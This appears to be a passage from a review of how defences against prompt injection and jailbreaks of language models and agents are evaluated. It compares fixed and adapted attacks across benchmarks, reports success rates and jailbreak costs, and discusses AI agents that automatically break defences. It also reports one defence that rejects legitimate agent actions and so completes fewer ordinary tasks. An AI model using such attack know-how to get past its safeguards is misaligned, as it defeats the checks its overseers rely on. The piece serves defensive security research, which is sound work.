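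The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, but the original papers had reported success rates near zero for the majority. Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, try to keep the model's attention on the user's own request. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, while an adapted automated attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Human participants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. Against RPO, a defence against jailbreaks, two automated attacks succeeded 96% and 98% of the time.

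These rates can't be used to rank the defences, as Nasr and colleagues acknowledge, because the tests differed from one defence to the next. Supporters of fixed lists cite this as a drawback of adapting attacks. But a benchmark can keep its tasks fixed while the attacks change. Nasr and colleagues did this when they used HarmBench, a 2024 benchmark, to test jailbreak defences with their own attacks.

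#### How newer benchmarks choose attacks

Most evaluations of agents still use one fixed attack strategy, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026). Newer benchmarks go beyond this to varying degrees. *AgentDyn* (2026) combines three attacks based on fixed templates with one adapted by hand to the benchmark's scenarios. On GPT-5-mini, the template attacks succeeded 0.4%, 0% and 0.4% of the time, and the adapted attack succeeded 2.1% of the time. Adaptation also brought a limited improvement on GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

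*AgentDyn* concludes that attacks on agents now lag behind defences. This seems to contradict Nasr and colleagues, but they put far more effort into their attacks and tested defences that researchers had added to models, while these *AgentDyn* figures are for recent models themselves. An attack success rate of 2.1% may mean the model is robust or the attack is weak, and *AgentDyn* describes finding strong attacks on the newest models as an open problem.

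*AutoDojo* (2026) automatically adapts its attack to each of ten defences. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, five of these defences kept the fixed attack's success rate close to its minimum. The adapted attack succeeded more often against four of the five, and only the fifth, Progent, still kept its success rate low. An evaluator who ran only the fixed attack could not have distinguished Progent from the other four. Some of the defences that restrict what the whole system can do, rather than filtering text or adding instructions, gave real protection even against the adapted attack.

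Other evaluations measure how much effort an attack takes. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, gives success rates for different numbers of attempts. Attackers succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time with one attempt and 20.0% within 15 attempts. Against Claude Opus 5, they succeeded only 2.0% of the time within 15. If every attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 3.1% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed 38% of the time. The observed rate of 20.0% suggests that some test cases are much easier to attack than others, so repeated attempts on the hard ones add little.

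In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each took less than $300. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no jailbreak that worked across requests for less than an estimated $14,000. A price is more informative than a verdict of "broken" because it shows how much protection a defence gives even if a determined attacker can get past it. But the $14,000 figure reflects only known attacks, and a better attack could cost less.

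#### What counts as adaptive

Researchers disagree about which attacks to call adaptive. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents, uses the published methods PAIR and TAP as adaptive attacks, while Nasr and colleagues list TAP among the generic attacks. Both descriptions make some sense, because these methods adjust each attempt to the model's last response, but nobody designed them for this defence. They succeeded more often than the original attacks, though still rarely.

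The same paper reworded the original attacks to get around its defence, and none of the reworded attacks succeeded. But they also succeeded less often than the originals when there was no defence, so their failure is poor evidence that the defence works.

A defence can also pass almost any test by refusing too much. *APEX* (2026) reports that one rival defence rejected more of the agent's actions under adaptive attacks. Fewer attacks succeeded, but the agent also completed fewer legitimate tasks. Clean accuracy shows some of this loss of usefulness for image classifiers, but for agents the evaluator has to measure how many ordinary tasks they complete while under attack.

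### Whether adaptation can be automated

Software that adapted attacks to each defence might give an evaluator the strength of an adaptive attack with the convenience of a fixed list. Tramèr and colleagues said in 2020 that such automation was impossible. A year later, *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* showed that a search through known components could beat AutoAttack on ten models, so at least part of the work can be automated. That search could only combine components that people had given it, whereas language models can read a paper, study the code and write something new.

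*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language model agents can adapt attacks well enough to break image defences. An agent receives a defence's paper and code, and must produce images that fool the defended model. The evaluator can check the result automatically by measuring the defended model's accuracy on those images.

According to an earlier version of the paper, the researchers chose the defences by first narrowing 612,495 papers down to 211 that proposed clearly different defences and had public code. They could get the code to run for only 46 of these, mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions. Some papers had more than one implementation, which brought the total to 51. The researchers added 24 defences from a self-study course, whose authors had rewritten published defences to make the code easy to analyse.

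The best combination of agents broke 87% of the course defences but only 37% of the real ones. Since the course defences came from the same literature as the real ones, much of the difference probably comes from untidy research code rather than stronger defences. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13%, although their scores on the course defences were close, at 79% and 75%.

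Those scores date from 2025 and may be out of date. The project's public results, in Carlini's *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, cover models only up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Other researchers had already broken some of the benchmark's defences, so a model might have seen the solution in training. The researchers found that giving agents the earlier attack paper didn't significantly help, but a more capable model might make better use of it. They also warn that they may have simplified some defences, so a success on the benchmark doesn't prove that the original defence is broken.

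The 2026 results on language models are stronger but more mixed. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents developed white-box attacks that beat more than 30 existing methods in tests of jailbreaking and prompt injection. The agents did significantly worse without access to those methods, so they were building on human work. Improving a general attack is also a different task from working out why a particular defence stops it.

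*AutoDojo* adapts to individual defences using few queries, but its success depends on the model. *APEX* tried it on an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Flash and left it out of the reported tests because it did little better than the original attacks. The paper says that this finding applies only to this attack and model.

Automation therefore changes the effort needed to find a weakness more than it changes what a failed search shows. An adversarial example counts equally whether an agent or a person finds it, but if an agent finds nothing, the evaluator still has to ask whether the agent analysed the defence correctly. Evaluators could reasonably add an automated adaptive attack to the minimal test, keep the agent's model, instructions and computing budget fixed so that others can repeat the attack, and have human experts test the defences that survive.
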